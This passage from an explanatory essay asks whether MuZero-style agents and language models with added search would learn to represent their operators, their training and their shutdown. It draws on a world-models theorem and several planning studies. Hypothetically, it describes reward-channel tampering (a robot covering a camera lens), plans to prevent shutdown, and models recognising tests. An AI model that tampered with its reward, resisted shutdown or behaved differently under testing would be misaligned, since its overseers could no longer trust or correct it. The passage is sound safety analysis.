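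They also discussed whether such an agent would tamper with its reward channel, the equipment and software that turn events into a numerical reward. In Atari, the agent can change the score only by playing. But suppose a cleaning robot earns 1 point whenever a camera shows a clean room, and the robot could cover the lens with a photograph of one. Training fits g to the rewards the robot actually received, so a good enough model might predict a point for covering the lens, and the search would then choose to do it. Alternatively, g might have learned to predict reward from the room being clean, in which case it would predict no reward for the photograph.

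Both versions of g fit the training data equally well until something covers the lens. If that happens once by accident, the stored reward favours the first version. So even in a broad world, the model will represent the reward channel as separate from the task only if its training data includes the channel failing, or if it generalises very well.

A related forum debate was about how much help the learning process needs. MuZero gets close guidance in chess, because every game ends with a result and self-play supplies an opponent of equal strength. One side argued that in an open world with rare rewards, a practical algorithm without such guidance might learn nothing. (MuZero scored 0 even in the very small world of Montezuma's Revenge.) The other side replied that an algorithm can have enough structure to learn and still find strategies its designers never imagined, as MuZero does in chess.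 Both sides accepted that methods like MuZero's would be more worrying in an open-ended environment.

Byrnes's *My AGI Threat Model* (2021) starts from an agent of this kind. It describes how people might build a very capable model-based reinforcement learner and how that agent might cause catastrophic accidents. For example, the agent might manipulate its reward signal or credit a reward to the wrong cause. Byrnes also expects designers to add rewards, such as one for curiosity, that would make the agent more capable but move its objective further from what they want. A curiosity reward would probably also broaden the agent's model, because when novelty is rewarded, an unfamiliar person in the room affects the reward even if they do nothing.

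### Silver's plan to learn from experience alone

David Silver, who led the development of AlphaZero, takes the optimistic side of this argument. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that a new generation of agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from their own experience, whereas today's language models learn from human data.

Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build superintelligence this way. Sequoia's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an investor's announcement, describes a "superlearner" that would discover everything for itself, from motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs, without pre-training or imitation. Sovereign AI (2026), a British state fund that has also invested, expects the company's systems to learn continuously. *Ineffable Intelligence adds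 six 'cofounders,' hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion. By September it had also made a deal for computing power and hired six senior people, three of whom had worked with Silver on AlphaStar. The investment and hiring are signs of confidence in the approach, but they don't show that it works.

Sequoia says that the agent will learn in "a world built to teach it". What the builders put into that world would strongly affect what the agent learns about its operators. A simulated world with rivers, tools and rival agents but no data centre would leave it as ignorant of them as MuZero is. Open-ended training games that keep generating new tasks inside such a world would do the same. An agent that learned continuously among the people who maintain it would at least have evidence of them.

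### A theorem about general agents

Some theory supports the view that an agent would have to learn about its world to handle a broad enough range of tasks. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that one can reconstruct a model of the environment from the choices of a sufficiently general agent, regardless of how the agent works internally.

In the theorem, the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and probabilities that never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state, receives a goal as input, and always makes the same choice given the same history and goal. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then moving directly to another, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. For every goal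 up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible, where δ is its failure rate.

Suppose a robot pushes a door that opens with an unknown probability. Researchers offer it two goals over ten pushes. It can turn left first and then have the door open at most k times, or turn right first and have it open more than k times. If the true probability is 0.7, the right-hand goal is better for k = 6, with a 65% chance of success, and the left-hand goal is better for k = 7, with a 62% chance. A competent robot therefore switches from right to left between 6 and 7, which reveals that the door opens about 70% of the time. Richens and colleagues apply the same procedure to every transition in the environment. The error in each estimated probability is at most

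√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability. In words, the estimate gets better as the agent fails less often and as it masters longer goals. With P = 0.5, a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.5, the error is at most 0.1. Raising the depth to 10,001 reduces it to 0.01, so an agent that often fails must still contain an accurate model if it can pursue very long goals.

The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If an operator steps in with probability 0.001, then at a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.5 the guarantee allows an error of about 0.006, six times the true probability. An agent could therefore satisfy the theorem while acting as though operators never stepped in.

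Richens and colleagues also tested the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error shrank with depth at about the rate in the formula.

### Agents with one task or a short horizon

MuZero has one objective in each game and no input for specifying another, so nobody can offer it the choice between left and right. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that theorems of this type assume the agent knows which task it has, and recover its world model by comparing its behaviour across tasks.

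A single task reveals far less about the environment. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much someone who knows nothing about an environment learns from seeing the best policy for one reward function. For an environment with s states and m actions, they learn s · log₂ m bits, because the policy reveals one correct action per state. With ten states and four actions, that is 20 bits, while describing the transitions takes 360 numbers. MuZero's network contains more information than its policy does, since it also predicts rewards and values, but success at one game doesn't prove that the network has to contain more.

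The theorem doesn't cover short-sighted agents either. Richens and colleagues prove that when an agent's goals all concern the state immediately after its first action, even perfect choices reveal no useful limits on the probabilities. Such an agent only has to know which action is more likely to succeed, so it makes the same choice whether the chances are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. MuZero does look far ahead, but it still falls outside the theorem because it has a single task.

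If engineers built a MuZero that could pursue any goal on a Go board, the theorem would guarantee that it had a model of Go. The theorem would guarantee a model of operators only if the environment included them and the agent succeeded at goals that depend on them.

The theorem still wouldn't cover permanent shutdown, because an agent that can't restart can't reach any other state, as the theorem requires. The proof also relies on goals that repeat a transition many times. An interruption followed by a restart fits both conditions much better. The agent remains outside the environment, like Alexei with his video game, so the theorem doesn't imply an embedded self-model.

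### Criticism of the theorem

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that no realistic agent is equally good at everything. They prove that if an agent chooses actions using only the current state and goal, and is less than optimal, no failure rate below 1 can hold for all goals as depth increases. Because small weaknesses compound, an agent that does 99% as well as possible on one stage of a task may do only 0.7% as well as possible (0.99⁵⁰⁰) on 500 such stages in a row.

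Their alternative tests one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition. An agent that does well on these goals must estimate that transition accurately, but it can be completely wrong about others. He and colleagues found similar unevenness in MuZero, whose model is most accurate where the agent usually goes. However, Lu and colleagues' test takes the transition's true probability as an input, so it can only check whether an agent knows facts the tester already knows.

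The objection is weaker than it might seem, because the original proof uses only n of the possible goals, and an agent could be good at those and bad at others. Harwood and colleagues object instead that the goals themselves are unnatural, since few people would ask a robot to make a door open at most seven times out of ten.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random and agents that see only part of the environment. Another version of the result requires success at far fewer goals. Random choices make the recovered model less accurate, but the agent still has to learn about its environment.

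Richens and colleagues note that their theorem shows the policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model, but not whether the agent uses that information to plan. This limit matters more for strategic awareness, because Carlsmith's definition requires the agent to plan with that information.

### What a value objective may still discard

More varied data would not change what MuZero's loss rewards. An office robot whose only task is to fetch coffee could still ignore a colleague who, like the harmless person on the screen, never affects that task.

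Changing the training objective is one way to put people into the model. According to *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026), the main advantage of a world model is that it separates how the world works from what the agent should do, so the agent can reuse the model for new tasks. MuZero's training mixes the two. A loss for predicting observations would make the model retain information about the colleague if they took up enough of the image.

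Giving the agent more goals could have the same effect without a new kind of loss. The colleague is irrelevant when the agent fetches coffee but essential when it delivers a message to them. A single network that had to predict values for both tasks, with the task as an input, would have to represent the colleague. This fits both the theorem and Grimm et al.'s finding that fewer models qualify as the requirements grow.

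Neither solution is enough for facts that never reach the data. Engineers who wanted MuZero to represent the missing parts of its situation would have to change what they record and what they train on:

| Missing from the model | Changes that would encourage the model to represent it |
|---|---|
| Operators | Visible signs of which operator is present, and rewards that depend on what that operator does |
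| Amount of search | The number of simulations as an input, with different numbers in different games |
| Training | Tasks that continue across weight updates, with signs of each update in the input and rewards that depend on its effects |
| Shutdown | Records that continue after the program stops, with the lost reward included in the value targets |

Even the full set might add only a few variables to the model. A network that receives the number of simulations as an input could learn that 800 simulations win more often than 8 without representing a computer. To form a general idea of computation or of people, the agent would need to encounter the same facts in many forms, so that the general idea predicted better than a separate rule for each case.

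### Planning over longer distances

Plans that involve operators may also be long. Two studies from 2026 found that planning in learned latent models is much less reliable for more distant goals.

In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) tested models that predict how a robot's actions will change what it sees. Each model predicted five steps ahead, and the planner ranked actions by how closely their predicted results resembled a target image. It reliably ranked an expert's actions above random ones only when the target was five to ten steps away, whereas whole tasks took 16 to 53 steps. Making the predictor 81 times larger didn't help.

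The planner did worse on distant targets because it scored similarity to the target, and a robot sometimes has to move away from the target first, for example to get its gripper into position. Model error was not the main cause, since even with the real simulator in place of the learned model, success fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from five steps away to twenty. With the same amount of computation, extending the planner's predictions as far as the goal raised success on full tasks from 30% to 47%, and using targets only five steps apart raised it to 76%.

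*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) reached a similar diagnosis with LeWM, the reward-free system from the study of faithful latent models. These results all come from one toy environment, two rooms joined by a door. The planner reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of those 100 steps away. It chose actions by the distance between latent states, which stopped growing and eventually shrank as the true distance increased. When Singh left the model unchanged but replaced this measure with a small network that estimated the number of steps to the goal, success at 100 steps rose to 98%. On the original developers' version of the model, whose predictions were less accurate, a similar network raised success only from 14% to 34%.

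The falling success rates are weaker evidence against scaling MuZero than they seem, because neither study tested MuZero, which already has a learned value to estimate how well things will go beyond the end of its search. Singh's repair works in a similar way. But a learned value is reliable mainly in familiar situations. If a plan leads through a situation the agent has never experienced, such as the aftermath of disabling a new kind of switch, MuZero would need either a much longer accurate search or a value that generalised unusually well.

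### Language models start with the missing content

Language models learn about AI systems, developers and testing before they receive any reward. In the first stage of training, they predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of documents, including news reports, technical papers and fiction about computers that people try to switch off.

A network trained to predict the next word might be given a report that begins "The engineers took the model offline because" and goes on to describe a security fault. If the network gives the correct next word a probability of 0.02, its loss on that word is −ln 0.02, or 3.9. Knowing why engineers take models offline might raise the probability to 0.2 and reduce the loss to 1.6. Operators and shutdowns appear in the input, vary between documents and affect the prediction, so training favours representing them. The same knowledge would not reduce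 MuZero's loss in the games it plays.

Text also describes events that the model could never record itself. MuZero's data stop when its program stops, but an article about a shutdown continues with what the engineers did next. Thousands of documents likewise describe retraining from the outside.

Situational awareness requires a system to connect what it knows about AI systems to itself. Developers can help a language model do this by telling it, through later training and written instructions, that it is an AI system and which company made it. Companies now look for signs of this awareness before they release a model, and some have reported signs that their models recognise when they are being tested.

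A model could recognise some tests just by their artificial style, so signs that it recognises a test don't establish that it understands who is testing it or why. They still clearly distinguish it from AlphaZero, which receives the same input for a chess position in a test as in a match.

### Adding search to a language model

A system that combined a language model with a search like MuZero's could have both knowledge of the world and the ability to plan. The language model could propose actions, predict their consequences in words and estimate how good the results would be. The system could then consider Carlsmith's two questions, about more computing power and about preventing a shutdown, as part of its search.

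The combination would remove the main reason for saying that MuZero lacks strategic awareness, but would not by itself show that the new system has it. The scope of the search matters as much as what the network has learned. A language model that searches for mathematical proofs may have been trained on a great deal of text about data centres, but if every node in its search tree is a proof state, none of the plans it considers can involve a data centre.

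The plans a search can choose also depend on what is proposed to it. Alrasheed and colleagues combined a world model with a pre-trained robot policy that takes images and written instructions. The policy suggested eight sequences of actions and the world model picked the most promising, which raised the success rate from 65% to 77%. On tasks with new objects or movements, the success rate stayed near zero because the policy's suggestions were bad and the world model could only choose among them. Similarly, a search can't choose a plan to influence its operators unless something proposes one.

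Even if such plans enter the tree, the predictions about them may be wrong, or the value estimates may not account for them. Researchers could test this by changing a fact about the operators while keeping the task the same. For example, they could tell the system that a second operator will restart any process the system disables, and see whether its predictions and chosen plan change to match. As with the corner bonus in Go, the test is informative only if the facts and routes are new to the system.

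Passing that test would be good evidence of strategic awareness, but it would not show that the system wants power. A planner can also use an accurate model of its operators to cooperate with them, for instance by saving its work before a shutdown it expects.
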